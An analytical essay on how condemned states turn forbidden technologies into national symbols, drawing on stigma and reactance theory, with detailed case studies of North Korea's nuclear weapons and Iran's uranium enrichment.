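# Defiant pariah identity: when condemned states make a forbidden technology a national symbol, and whether frontier AI could follow

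## What stigma does between states, and how states answer it

A defiant pariah identity is a national self-image in which keeping a condemned technology or practice stands for resistance to outsiders. Other states, international bodies and campaigners publicly condemn a state's conduct to make it stop, which scholars call shaming. Sometimes the conduct does stop. South Africa's leaders dismantled apartheid in the early 1990s after decades as outcasts. Iran's leaders, by contrast, answered condemnation of their uranium enrichment by declaring it a national right. Enrichment produces reactor fuel and, taken further, material for a bomb. In *Stigma Management in International Relations*, Adler-Nissen (2014) writes that shaming was "arguably" effective in South Africa but may only have entrenched Iran's rulers.

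North Korea's nuclear weapons and Japan's whaling are the other well-known cases in which a condemned practice became a national symbol. To judge whether frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could also become one, we need to know how condemnation affects a government, and whether that effect can be separated from the security, money and bureaucratic interests that make governments keep valuable technologies anyway.

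### From Goffman's outcasts to outcast states

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave stigma its modern sense in 1963, in a book about people whom others shun for some trait that is "deeply discrediting". Later writers often dropped his qualification that whether a trait is discrediting depends on what others expect of the person who has it. As Rogstad (2019) points out in *Stigmatisation in International Relations*, Goffman wanted "a language of relationships, not attributes". The Netherlands and Brazil, for example, enrich uranium without being treated as outcasts for it.

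A stigma between states is a mark of moral discredit that other states attach to a state, lowering its standing. Adler-Nissen takes its components from the sociologists Bruce Link and Jo Phelan: others label the state, tie the label to a stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and finally cut the state's status and discriminate against it. A label alone is not a stigma. Her example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries publicly and affects how much aid they get, but does not make low-ranked countries outcasts. Rogstad thinks she draws this line too sharply, since governments with the power to punish can use a ranking.

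Adler-Nissen argues that states condemn offenders because they are unsure which norms they really share, and condemnation settles the matter for a while, much as public executions once did within a country. Condemnation is therefore aimed at other states as well as the offender, and it may teach them the consequences of the offense even if it fails completely with the offender. Judging a campaign of stigma only by the target's behavior misses this effect on other states.

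### Three answers: Germany, Austria, Cuba

Stigma recognition means that the condemned state accepts that it did wrong and tries to regain its standing. Adler-Nissen's example is West Germany. In 1945 the Western Allies treated Germans as pariahs, and until June they forbade their own soldiers to speak even to German children. West German leaders sought acceptance from their accusers. They helped found the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and joined NATO in 1955, and from the 1980s politicians and intellectuals addressed the Nazi past through memorials and open debate. By 2007 the positions had shifted so far that when Poland's prime minister argued at a European Union summit that his country would have more votes had the Nazis not killed so many Poles, the other governments treated Poland as the one behaving badly. The case is weak evidence of what shame can do alone, because Germany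 was defeated and occupied, and the Cold War soon gave the Western powers a strong reason to take its western half back.

Austria's government responded differently in 2000, with what Adler-Nissen calls stigma rejection, in which the condemned state accepts the norm but denies having broken it. Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party had joined the ruling coalition, and Haider had praised Hitler's employment policies. The other fourteen EU members cut bilateral contacts and stopped backing Austrian candidates for international posts. At a summit in Portugal the leaders dropped the usual group photograph because several did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor, Wolfgang Schüssel. Schüssel argued that Austria was a democracy in good standing and that the fourteen were overriding its voters, but he never argued that xenophobia was acceptable. Smaller members such as Denmark began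 to sympathize. In September a committee of three reported that Austria respected common European values and that the measures had strengthened the Freedom Party. The fourteen lifted the measures while the party was still in office.

Of the three examples, Austria is the closest to a case of stigma alone, because the measures did little material damage. Adler-Nissen argues that they still ended Austrians' broad support for the EU. She also suggests that they may have helped the far right win a third of the seats in parliament in 2008, but that is harder to believe after eight years of domestic politics.

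Cuba's leaders went furthest, practicing counter-stigmatization, in which the condemned state takes pride in the label and calls its accusers the real wrongdoers. The United States imposed an embargo in 1960, engineered Cuba's expulsion from the Organization of American States in 1962, and in 1996 passed the Helms-Burton Act, which penalized foreign companies for trading with the island. Cuban officials called the embargo genocide and presented their country as the leader of the poor and left-governed states of the region. In 2004, American diplomats in Havana put up Christmas lights around a neon "75", the number of dissidents the government had jailed the year before. The Cuban authorities responded with billboards outside the mission showing American soldiers torturing prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In 2009, the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3, and the Organization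 of American States offered to take Cuba back. Fidel Castro refused to rejoin an institution he called disgraceful.

Adler-Nissen reads this as a symbolic victory for the weaker side. She wrote before the United States and Cuba restored diplomatic relations in 2015 and before Donald Trump's first administration tightened the restrictions again, so the victory looks less settled now. She also notes that Cuba had help, first from the Soviet Union and later from Venezuela, and argues that counter-stigmatization requires a minimum of economic strength or allies.

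Rogstad adds a fourth response, evasion, in which the government admits the conduct but explains it away by saying that others provoked it, that it is trivial, or that everyone does it. Evasion is easy to confuse with defiance, and the difference matters for weapons. Leaders who say they built a bomb only because an enemy threatened them are evading, since they still concede that the bomb needs an excuse, while leaders who parade it as proof of the nation's greatness are defiant and make no such concession.

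### Why a stigma needs an audience

Cuba's success depended on which states were willing to join the condemnation. Goffman's followers use the term "audience of normals", which among states means the states in good standing whose shared disapproval gives a stigma its force. Adler-Nissen defines this audience by what it tries to do, which allows for the possibility that it fails, and in Cuba's case the audience hardly formed. President Clinton sent envoys to Mexico City, Ottawa and Brussels to win support for the Helms-Burton Act, but Canada's foreign minister rejected the idea that Congress could tell other countries how to treat a third one.

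Stigma also requires some common ground. Rogstad cites an example from the political scientist Ayşe Zarakol, who imagines her conservative grandmother meeting Himba women in northern Namibia, who go topless. The grandmother could not shame them, because they belong to a different society and have no reason to care what she thinks. Zarakol concludes that a stigma works only when its bearer has internalized the norm. Rogstad considers that too demanding and thinks it is enough for the bearer to be aware of the norm and the penalty. Russian leaders, for example, need not believe in the sanctity of borders to know the harm they suffer when others succeed in labeling them aggressors.

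Adler-Nissen thinks two conditions decide how accused states respond. States that share the norm and respect the accuser tend to repent or protest their innocence. States that do not can respond with pride if they have enough money or friends to live with disapproval.

### Reactance: why anyone would want to defy

A state's ability to withstand the consequences of defiance does not explain why it would want to defy. The most developed explanation of that wish is reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966. Reactance is the urge to reassert a freedom one values when someone threatens to take it away. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues, 2026) reviews sixty years of work on the theory.

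Reactance requires that a person believe they have a freedom, which means knowing of it and feeling able to use it. The freedom must also matter to them. Brehm held that reactance is strongest when nothing else would meet the same need, as when someone takes food from a hungry person who has no other, though researchers have seldom tested this part of the theory. A ban eliminates the freedom, while pressure only endangers it. People react more strongly when the threat is more severe and when someone is more plainly trying to change their minds. To restore the freedom, they may do the forbidden thing, which Brehm called the boomerang effect, as when newly underage college students drank more after the American drinking age rose from 18 to 21. They may also encourage others to do it or turn against whoever made the threat, and the forbidden thing often becomes more attractive to them.

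If all this fails, people may give up, in a state close to learned helplessness. This finding also weakens the theory, because a theory that allows for both defiance and surrender explains very little after the fact unless one can say beforehand whether the person had a realistic hope of getting the freedom back.

Reactance applies much less well to governments, because a government has no single mind in which an urge could arise. Ministries, armies and firms bargain over policy, and some of them want the condemned thing for their own reasons. Official anger may also be staged. Zarakol claims that stigma affects states just as it affects individuals, but Viatcheslav Morozov objects that this treats states as human beings. Rogstad and Adler-Nissen avoid the problem by studying only public words and deeds, and Adler-Nissen says she is not trying to "get inside people's heads". This makes their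 method much less useful here, because it cannot show whether reactance, which is a motive, was at work.

Reactance still partly carries over to states, because leaders and citizens are individuals, and people can feel reactance on behalf of others. In *Observing the restriction of another person*, Sittenthaler, Traut-Mattausch and Jonas (2015) asked 197 people in Salzburg to imagine that a company refused, for no apparent reason, to interview either them or a friend for a job. When they were refused themselves, Austrian and German participants and Arab immigrants reported almost identical reactance, about 4.3 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the friend was refused, the immigrants, whose sense of self depended more on their ties to others, scored 4.65 and the Austrians and Germans 4.01. A further study found that people with this more interdependent sense of self reacted more strongly on others'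 behalf only when the person restricted belonged to their own group. The paper also reports earlier work in which people from collectivist cultures resisted a restriction from outsiders but went along with the same restriction from members of their own group.

This suggests that, for nations too, the identity of the accuser may matter more than the accusation. But the participants were rating their feelings about a job interview, which is far removed from foreign policy. In the comparison condition the imagined applicant got the job, so the scale may have partly measured disappointment at not getting it.

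Rosenberg and colleagues report a 2021 experiment that bears directly on whether pride or fear explains defiance. A controlling message aroused the most reactance in people who had felt safe and certain beforehand. Among people who felt uncertain, controlling and supportive messages had the same effect. It is far from certain that states behave like this, but if they did, wounded pride would be more likely in secure states, while frightened states would have other reasons for keeping the technology.

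### Four pressures that arrive together

After Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, Western governments denounced it as an aggressor, froze the assets of prominent Russians, cut trade with whole sectors of its economy and suspended it from the G8. Russian leaders denied doing anything wrong and banned Western farm produce. In Rogstad's account, the stigma and the punishment came so close together that no observer could tell which one prompted a particular response.

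Stigma usually comes with sanctions, denial controls or a military threat, and each gives a government its own reason to hold out. Stigma by itself takes away only standing, so it is the only one of these pressures where explaining defiance requires injured pride. Sanctions take away trade, money or travel, and officials and firms that have learned to profit from the resulting shortages gain a reason to prolong them. Denial controls withhold materials, chips or know-how, and a government that can no longer buy these abroad has a sound commercial reason to build at home, whether or not the controls carry moral condemnation. A military threat raises the value of anything that might deter an attack.

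Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, examine cases where threats and force seem to strengthen a government's resolve, although they raise the expected harm from resisting and so ought to weaken it. They explain this by reputation and honor. One version of their explanation relies less on emotion than Brehm's, because even leaders who don't feel insulted can see that yielding once may bring further demands. They also list alternative explanations that anyone claiming provocation has to rule out: a third factor behind both the threat and the resolve, information revealed by the threat, and sunk costs.

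A state can also be isolated before it has a nuclear program. Its insecurity then drives the program, and condemnation of the program comes afterward. *Pariah states and nuclear proliferation* (Harkavy, 1981) describes small, isolated states that could not find a strong ally to protect them. Taiwan, South Africa and Israel fit this description best, and none of them had become an outcast because of a nuclear program. They doubted that anyone would sell them arms or stand by them if their survival was at stake, so they considered nuclear weapons as "equalizers". South Korea fit less well. Its president reportedly said that the country would have to develop its own bomb if it lost the protection of the American nuclear umbrella.

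The political scientist Richard Betts had already sorted the motives for seeking the bomb in 1977. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Paranoids, Pygmies and Pariahs* (2010), reduces them to fear and ambition, or security and status. Betts left room for defiance. He wrote that coercing or buying off a state that wanted prestige might well backfire, because prestige is "the desire not to be in a position of either victim or supplicant". But he thought that states motivated by security deserved the most worry. If he and Harkavy are right, pariah status and nuclear weapons would coincide even if no government had ever resented being condemned, so counting how often they coincide cannot establish that stigma had any effect.

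### Telling defiance from interest

Better evidence has to come from inside a single country's history, starting with the order of events. If stigma causes the hardening, the hardening should follow the condemnation fairly closely, at a time when the state's enemies and the value of the technology have not changed much. Stigma cannot explain the origin of a program that began in secret years before anyone condemned it. It can at most explain why leaders later refused to end the program or began to celebrate it. Even a clear sequence can mislead, because foreign governments condemn loudest just after a test or the opening of a new plant. Every escalation therefore falls between two rounds of condemnation, and can be read as a response to the first or as the cause of the second.

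Losses are better evidence of a state's motive when they can be measured. A government acting from interest stops a practice when it loses more than it gains, so continuing past that point is a sign of pride. The gains counted must include those to a ministry or an industry, even when the country as a whole loses. They must also include bargaining value, since Harkavy noted that some pariahs' prospects had improved partly because they threatened to go nuclear. This test is nearly useless for nuclear weapons, because leaders who believe their survival is at stake will rationally accept almost any loss. It works much better for a small industry with published accounts.

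Public symbols, such as anniversaries, monuments and constitutional clauses, are the easiest evidence of a defiant identity to collect. They show that leaders have stopped making excuses for the technology, since a government that was merely protecting an interest would often do better to keep quiet. But symbols take little effort to create, and leaders who want the technology for its military or commercial value also gain by making it a matter of national pride. A symbol therefore proves that the identity exists, but not that it affects policy. It is stronger evidence of that effect when it prevents the same leaders from backing down later, when they might want to.

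The remaining group is people with no stake in the practice, who earn no wages from it and are no safer for it. If their support rises after foreigners condemn it, material interest is a poor explanation. The evidence is stronger if support rises when a rival condemns the practice and stays flat when a friend does, as Rochelle Terman's theory that shaming depends on the relationship between the two sides predicts. Such opinion is hard to measure where the state controls the news, because citizens hear their government's version of the condemnation and may be afraid to answer a pollster frankly. Austrians' turn against the EU after 2000 looks like this kind of evidence from a country with a free press, but Adler-Nissen offers it as a historian's judgment, without polls from before and after.

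## North Korea: nuclear weapons written into the constitution

North Korean officials were talking about a bomb of their own about thirty years before anyone condemned them for seeking one. In 1962 the foreign minister, Pak Song Chol, asked the Soviet ambassador who could impose a treaty on countries that had no nuclear weapons but were "perhaps successfully working in that direction". *Assessing North Korean Nuclear Intentions and Capacities* (Hymans, 2008) reports this and similar remarks from the archives of former communist states. In 1976 North Korean diplomats told Hungarian colleagues that North Korea already had warheads aimed at cities in South Korea and Japan. North Korea's allies dismissed this as bluster, but concluded that the leadership wanted the bomb for some mixture of security and prestige, and tried to keep it from getting the means to build one.

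So stigma did not start the program, but it may have influenced the government's later shift from denying that it wanted nuclear weapons to celebrating them and then writing them into the constitution.

### Denial, 1985 to 2003

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union agreed to renew its nuclear assistance if North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then found that the country had been separating plutonium, a bomb material, since 1989, and possibly had enough for one or two bombs. In February 1993 the agency's board demanded access to two suspected waste sites. In March the United States and South Korea resumed a large military exercise they had cancelled the year before, and within days North Korea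 gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea gave both events as reasons for its withdrawal, calling the exercise a nuclear threat and the inspectors biased. Its officials claimed no right to a bomb and insisted that they were not building one, which is stigma rejection in Adler-Nissen's sense. The Security Council asked North Korea in May to reconsider. In June, after American negotiators gave assurances against the use of force, the government suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactors and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and a promise of normal relations. The deal let both sides postpone the question of how much plutonium North Korea had already made, so neither had to admit any wrongdoing.

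That arrangement broke down in 2002. President George W. Bush named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil", American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret, and the fuel shipments stopped. On January 10, 2003, four days after a critical IAEA resolution, the government left the NPT. In its announcement it complained of Bush's label and of an American plan for preemptive attack, and it invoked the nation's dignity and right to exist. Yet after ten years of accusation, it still denied any intention of making nuclear weapons rather than claiming them with pride. In February 2005, after the invasion of Iraq, the foreign ministry announced for the first time that the country had built them.

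Deterrence explains North Korea's move from denial to announcement well. A government without a working weapon has good reason to deny that it wants one, because admitting it may invite an attack. Once it has the weapon, it has to tell its enemies, because a weapon they don't know about can't deter them. The move therefore followed the country's technical progress more closely than what foreigners said about it.

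### From the first test to the law of 2022

The Security Council condemned a series of North Korean missile launches in July 2006, and on October 9 North Korea tested its first nuclear device. Hymans (2007) quotes the official announcement, which included the usual language of self-defense but also praise for a "great leap forward" achieved with "indigenous wisdom and technology, 100 percent". The claim that the bomb was homemade was dubious and served no military purpose. The device produced perhaps a tenth of the expected four kilotons, and Hymans argues that the country's deterrent was less credible afterward than when outsiders had to guess at its abilities. He suspects that Kim Jong Il had been pressing his engineers to test before they were ready, out of pride as much as fear. Other analysts thought the test was a response to an American crackdown on North Korean bank accounts, or an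 attempt to hurt Bush in the midterm elections.

The clearest case of condemnation followed by defiance came in 2009. On April 13 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch in a statement by its president, which is milder than a resolution. The next day North Korea quit the six-nation disarmament talks. At the end of April it demanded an apology from the Council and threatened a nuclear test if it didn't get one, and on May 25 it carried out the test. The demand looks like a reaction to injured standing, since an apology would have made the country no safer. But the leadership may well have already planned the test and used the condemnation as the occasion for it, because engineers usually need many months to prepare an underground test.

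In April 2012 the parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, amended the constitution's preamble to credit Kim Jong Il with having made the country a nuclear-armed state. He had died only four months earlier, and his son Kim Jong Un, who was still in his twenties, had little claim to rule except his descent. The amendment was part of a eulogy and helped the succession. It came rather late for a reply to foreign critics, since the UN Security Council's last resolution against a North Korean test was almost three years old.

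The UN Security Council passed resolutions against North Korea in January and March 2013, and the country held its third nuclear test between them. On March 28, American stealth bombers flew a practice mission over South Korea. Three days later the ruling party adopted *byungjin*, the "parallel development" of the economy and nuclear weapons. *Byungjin and the Sources of Pyongyang's Paranoia* recounts that Kim Il Sung had used the same slogan in 1962 for building up the army alongside the economy. On April 1 the assembly passed a law on the country's nuclear status. SBS's *'Threat to peace, security'* summarizes the law as allowing North Korea to use nuclear weapons to repel an attack by a hostile nuclear state and to retaliate. The events of those three months came too close together to single out one as the cause.

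The law of September 2022 is easier to interpret because condemnation from the Security Council had weakened by then. In May of that year, Russia and China had vetoed what would have been the Council's first new sanctions on North Korea since 2017. If condemnation were driving the legislation, the most defiant law should not have come so soon after that veto. The law's main provisions concern war. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists five conditions for a preemptive nuclear strike, one of which is an imminent attack on the leadership. South Korea has a plan for such an attack, called Kill Chain, which would use precision weapons to destroy missile launchers and command posts.

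In his *Policy Speech at the Seventh Session of the 14th Supreme People's Assembly* (2022), Kim Jong Un accused the United States of spreading rumors to "demonize" his government, and said that nuclear weapons represented "our nation's dignity and honour". But he described the demonizing as part of an American plan to disarm the country and later overthrow its government. He presented the insult as dangerous because of what might follow it, so the speech doesn't show whether the insult would have mattered by itself.

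### The statements of 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, North Korea's assembly wrote the country's nuclear policy into the constitution. Kim Jong Un called it permanent basic law that "no one is allowed to flout", according to DW's *North Korea enshrines nuclear weapons in constitution* (2023). Two years later, in *Let Us Work Hard for the Dignity and Comprehensive Prosperity* (2025), he told the assembly that possessing a deterrent was "something sacred and absolute" and that anyone who asked the country to disarm was asking it to break its constitution. He also said the country had learned from sanctions how to grow stronger. In the same speech, he recalled Donald Trump fondly and offered to meet the Americans if they dropped their demand for denuclearization.

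The assembly amended the constitution again in March 2026, and the government put the new text online on November 11. In the translation published as North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, Article 56 describes the country as "a responsible nuclear-weapon state" that develops the weapons to guarantee its existence, deter war and protect peace. A government proud of being an outcast would not call itself "responsible". IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy* (2022), which discusses the same phrase in connection with the earlier law, suggests that the leadership wants the world to accept its arsenal as an accomplished fact, and perhaps also to reassure China and Russia. That is less defiant than Castro's refusal to rejoin the Organization of American States, because North Korea's leaders want to be counted among the states that have nuclear weapons and suffer no disgrace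 for it.

North Korea still responds quickly to condemnation. On Friday, June 12, 2026, American, Japanese and South Korean officials meeting in Tokyo reaffirmed their commitment to denuclearization. AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026) reports that by Sunday a North Korean spokesperson had dismissed this as "meaningless rhetoric," called the country's nuclear status irreversible, and cited American arms sales to Seoul and Tokyo as a justification. In September the IAEA adopted a critical resolution, and Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, accused the agency of double standards, according to CNA's *North Korea says its nuclear status is 'irreversible' after UN atomic agency rebuke* (2026). This last exchange is about as close as the North Korean record comes to a reaction to stigma alone, but it produced no new policy. Kim Yo Jong had already called the country's nuclear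 status a "line of no retreat" in June, as The Korea Times' *NK leader's sister says Pyongyang's nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026) records, and her brother had used the same phrase in 2022.

North Korea sometimes responded to military moves with its own. On October 3, 2026, it tested an intermediate-range missile, which South Korea's joint chiefs of staff interpreted as a protest against South Korea's successful test of a hypersonic glide vehicle (Cole 2026, *North Korea drops new constitution*).

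### How the emblem works at home

North Korea often uses national holidays to display its nuclear program. It carried out its fifth nuclear test on September 9, 2016, the anniversary of the state's founding. A year later, Kim celebrated the same holiday with a banquet for the scientists behind the sixth test. The assembly passed the 2022 law the day before the anniversary. Since 2023, the country has also observed Missile Industry Day on November 18, the date of a successful intercontinental missile launch in 2022.

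North Korea honors the people in its rocket and missile programs, and sometimes the equipment. Rocket scientists received new apartments in Pyongyang on Unha Street, which shares its name with the rocket they had built. After the November 2022 launch, the state awarded the title of Hero of the Republic to the truck that had carried the missile. In autumn 2026, Kim toured a new weapons museum whose exhibits include a Hwasong-20, a missile that North Korea claims can reach the American mainland.

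All this is meant to commemorate the population's sacrifices, which Kim described in a 2022 speech. He acknowledged that children had gone hungrier because of the program and that families had suffered terribly, and he gave the population more credit for the bomb than he gave the scientists. Foreign sanctions thus became part of the reason the weapons are precious. A leader who gave them up would have to explain to those families why they had gone hungry. Holding on to the weapons because of past sacrifices can therefore look like provocation, and in North Korea the head of state reminds people of those sacrifices.

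When North Korean officials speak of "dignity" and "sovereignty", they can be referring to security rather than expressing hurt feelings. At the UN in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Kim Son Gyong equated denuclearization with surrendering sovereignty, according to UN News' *Denuclearization 'tantamount' to surrendering sovereignty* (2025). In March 2026, Kim Jong Un told North Korea's assembly that only the strongest power could guarantee the nation's dignity, interests and victory, according to Michigan Public's *Kim vows to 'irreversibly' cement North Korea's nuclear status* (2026). For him, a country has dignity when nobody dares attack it, so how often officials use the word is weak evidence of whether they are reacting to stigma or to a threat.

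Outsiders know almost nothing about whether ordinary North Koreans share the pride. No independent pollster works in the country, each district has one candidate on the ballot, and the state imprisons dissenters. Researchers can interview people who have left, but these people chose to leave, and most come from the provinces along the Chinese border. Kim said in 2022 that the Americans hoped sanctions would make his people complain, so perhaps he does not take their support for granted. Nobody can check whether their support rises after foreigners condemn the program.

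### Three models and a theory of fear and pride

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) set out three models that are still the usual starting point. In the security model, a state builds the bomb to meet a military threat it cannot meet any other way. In the domestic politics model, the bomb serves particular people inside the state, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces, or politicians who need popularity. In the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of modernity and identity. Stigma could matter in any of the three, but the symbol itself is the reason for building only in the norms model.

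If the security model is right, the program should have begun under threat and become negotiable when the threat eased. It did begin under threat. American planes bombed the country for nearly three years during the Korean War, and the United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea from 1958 to 1991. The second part has some support too, since North Korea let inspectors in within months of the last of those weapons leaving. In a variant of the model, the program protects the ruling family more than the country, and the 2026 constitution supports this version. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate their use. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) interprets this as a way to ensure retaliation even if an enemy strike kills him. The American and Israeli attacks on Iran,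 which killed its supreme leader, are unlikely to have weakened that motive.

Sagan's main example of domestic politics driving nuclear policy is India's 1974 test. Indira Gandhi decided on it with a few advisers and scientists when her popularity was at a low point, and told her defense minister only ten days in advance. Her public support rose by a third within a month. Sagan's model predicts that lobbies will promote nuclear weapons and that decisions will come at politically convenient times. Outsiders can't see any such lobby in North Korea, and Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* traces nuclear policy to Kim Il Sung. Convenient timing is easier to find. The 2012 preamble's tribute to Kim Jong Il supported his untried heir, Kim Jong Un, and the assembly removed it in 2026, when Kim Jong Un no longer needed his father's prestige. 38 North's *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (2026) notes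 that the new preamble omits all praise of the two earlier Kims' achievements. The preamble's reference to nuclear weapons was removed along with that praise.

The norms model predicts gestures that have no military purpose, and North Korea has made many, including the boast about homegrown technology and the decorated truck. But it is hard to show that these gestures, rather than security, came first. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and concludes that domestic politics and norms influence nuclear decisions, but that security considerations underlie both. Sagan would warn against settling on security too quickly. He points out that leaders always claim to have acted for the nation's safety, and that historians who know a state built the bomb tend to work backward to find a threat that explains it.

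Hymans tries to avoid this choice. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he argued that the few leaders who definitely want the bomb share a conception of their nation that he calls oppositional nationalism. They intensely fear an outside enemy and are equally proud of their nation's ability to face it. Fear makes them want protection, pride makes them want a mark of power and autonomy, and together these emotions cut short the deliberation that such a risky step would normally require. His examples include Pierre Mendès-France, who started France's drive for the bomb in 1954 with the German occupation still fresh in memory, and Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who ordered India's 1998 tests within weeks of taking office.

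To test whether the Kims were oppositional nationalists, Hymans coded the leadership's New Year's messages from 1975 to 2008. He counted references to foreigners and scored each period from 0 to 1 for opposition and for nationalism. Every period scored high on both scales. The scores dipped somewhat in Kim Il Sung's last decade and returned to their earlier extremes under Kim Jong Il. Of 2,182 references to the outside world, 683 were to foreign enemies or foreign things in general and 288 were to the United States. Hymans concluded that the Kims set Korea against the whole world, so even a real reconciliation with Washington would probably not persuade them to disarm.

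This evidence supports Hymans's theory less than it seems to. The messages are propaganda, and after 1994 they appeared as unsigned editorials. The archival remarks show that the leaders wanted a bomb long before the end of the Cold War, which refutes scholars who had dated the ambition to the 1990s. But a government facing American nuclear weapons in 1962 had an ordinary reason to want its own. Hymans also badly underestimated North Korea's technical capacity. He expected one-man rule to ruin the program, as he thought it had in Romania and Libya, and wrote that the country was not even good at "turning out sausages". By 2017 it had tested a device many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. His forecast that neither threats nor inducements would make North Korea give up its nuclear ambition has held up much better.

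Hymans scored the messages for another purpose, but his results are the most useful evidence on the effect of stigma. The messages were about as hostile and proud between 1975 and 1984, when hardly anyone condemned the nuclear program, as they were after 1995, when condemnation was routine. The first serious condemnation came in 1993, during the decade when the messages were mildest. If these scores measure the national self-image at all, stigma did not create it. Hymans still gives stigma a smaller role, because he thinks the bomb can also symbolize a nation's tenacity under international condemnation, which it could hardly do if nobody condemned it.

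Fear and pride may also drive North Korea at different times. Choy (2010) assumes that needs form a hierarchy, and expects threats to identity to govern the country's choices only once its survival seems assured. That would fit the experiment in which controlling messages most provoked people who had felt safe. It would also fit the last few years. In September 2025 Kim said that the military situation around the country had never been worse, but that its nuclear forces had made it more secure than ever, and in the same speech he called those forces sacred. But a leader confident in his deterrent would sound confident even if his pride had never been hurt.

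Stigma probably contributed little to North Korea's decision to build and keep the weapons. It gave the leadership grievances and occasions for tests, and it helped make acceptance as a nuclear power a goal in itself. This last effect matters most because it has changed what North Korea asks for. In the 1990s its negotiators wanted fuel, reactors and assurances, but Kim now wants the other side to drop the accusation before he will negotiate.

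### What the clause can bind

The constitution places little legal restraint on Kim. An amendment needs two-thirds of the assembly, which votes unanimously on such matters, and under Article 90 Kim can remove deputies and veto whatever they pass. After the nuclear amendment of 2023, the assembly changed the constitution three more times in under three years. On Kim's instructions, it deleted peaceful reunification with the South, a national goal the state had proclaimed for decades. Article 89 probably just makes public nuclear command arrangements that had existed for years, according to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026).

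The 2012 preamble, which described North Korea as a "nuclear-armed state", did not prevent negotiations. Kim signed a declaration with Trump in June 2018 that committed him to work toward complete denuclearization, while that wording was still in force. His officials told the public that the talks would improve conditions for the economy. The next summit collapsed in 2019 over sanctions, and nobody at the time blamed the constitution.

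Entrenchment can still make retreat harder, for reasons that have little to do with legal force. Kim himself has repeatedly called the weapons irreversible, so giving them up would now damage his authority more than it would have in 2018. The clause also helps in bargaining, because a negotiator can claim to have no choice and refuse without arguing the merits. At the UN in September 2026, Kim Son Gyong described the country's nuclear status as fixed "both physically and legally", according to The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026). The physical part is surely the greater obstacle. Hymans observes that weapons programs become established in laboratories, ministries and armies, and that states usually abandon them only when the regime loses faith in itself or falls.

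In a 2022 speech, Kim swore never to give up nuclear weapons or negotiate over them, but he left himself a little room. He said the nuclear policy could change only if the world and the political and military situation on the peninsula changed first. The constitution is less restrictive, because Article 56 does not fix the number of warheads. He could accept a freeze or a limit on missiles without amending it.

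## Iran: uranium enrichment as a national right

Iran's leaders made a national symbol of uranium enrichment, an industrial process that other countries use to make reactor fuel. Unlike North Korea's leaders, who ended up celebrating the bomb, they have always denied wanting one. Iran also offers evidence that North Korea does not, because pollsters have questioned Iranians about the nuclear program since at least 2009 and the government accepted strict limits on it for several years.

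### How one plant can make fuel or bombs

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that splits easily enough to power most reactors or a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas and spin it very fast in tall cylinders called centrifuges. The heavier molecules drift toward the wall, so the gas near the middle contains a little more uranium-235. Operators feed that gas into the next centrifuge, and so on through hundreds of machines.

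Most power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but most of the work of reaching 90 percent is in the first few percent. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are heavier. A plant making 4 percent fuel has to remove about 825 of the heavier atoms, and reaching 90 percent means removing only about 167 more. At 60 percent, the level Iran reached in 2021, fewer than 5 heavier atoms remain for every 7 atoms of uranium-235. This count ignores the uranium-235 lost along the way, but a full calculation leads to the same conclusion.

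Inspectors can't tell from centrifuges alone what a country intends. They have to judge from how highly it enriches uranium, how much it stockpiles, and whether it is hiding nuclear work or designing warheads.

### From a secret plant to a national right

Iran began its centrifuge work in the 1980s, during its war with Iraq, and kept it secret until an exiled opposition group exposed the plant at Natanz in 2002. As in North Korea, condemnation did not start the program. Iran did have an early commercial grievance. Under the Shah, it had invested in Eurodif, a European enrichment company, and after the 1979 revolution it never received the uranium it expected. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to make their own fuel. Their argument is weakened by the fact that Iran has only one nuclear power station, which Russia already supplies with fuel.

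In 2003 Iran suspended enrichment during talks with Britain, France and Germany, which wanted the suspension to become permanent. In February 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council. That April, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad announced at a ceremony that Iran had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Dancers held up vials said to contain it. The government later made the anniversary of the announcement a National Day of Nuclear Technology and put an atom on a banknote.

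Iran's legal argument rests on Article IV of the NPT, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy but does not mention enrichment. Iran's government reads the right as including enrichment, and American governments have never agreed. Under Iran's reading, a demand to stop enriching asks it to accept a lower legal status than other members of a treaty that many already consider unequal.

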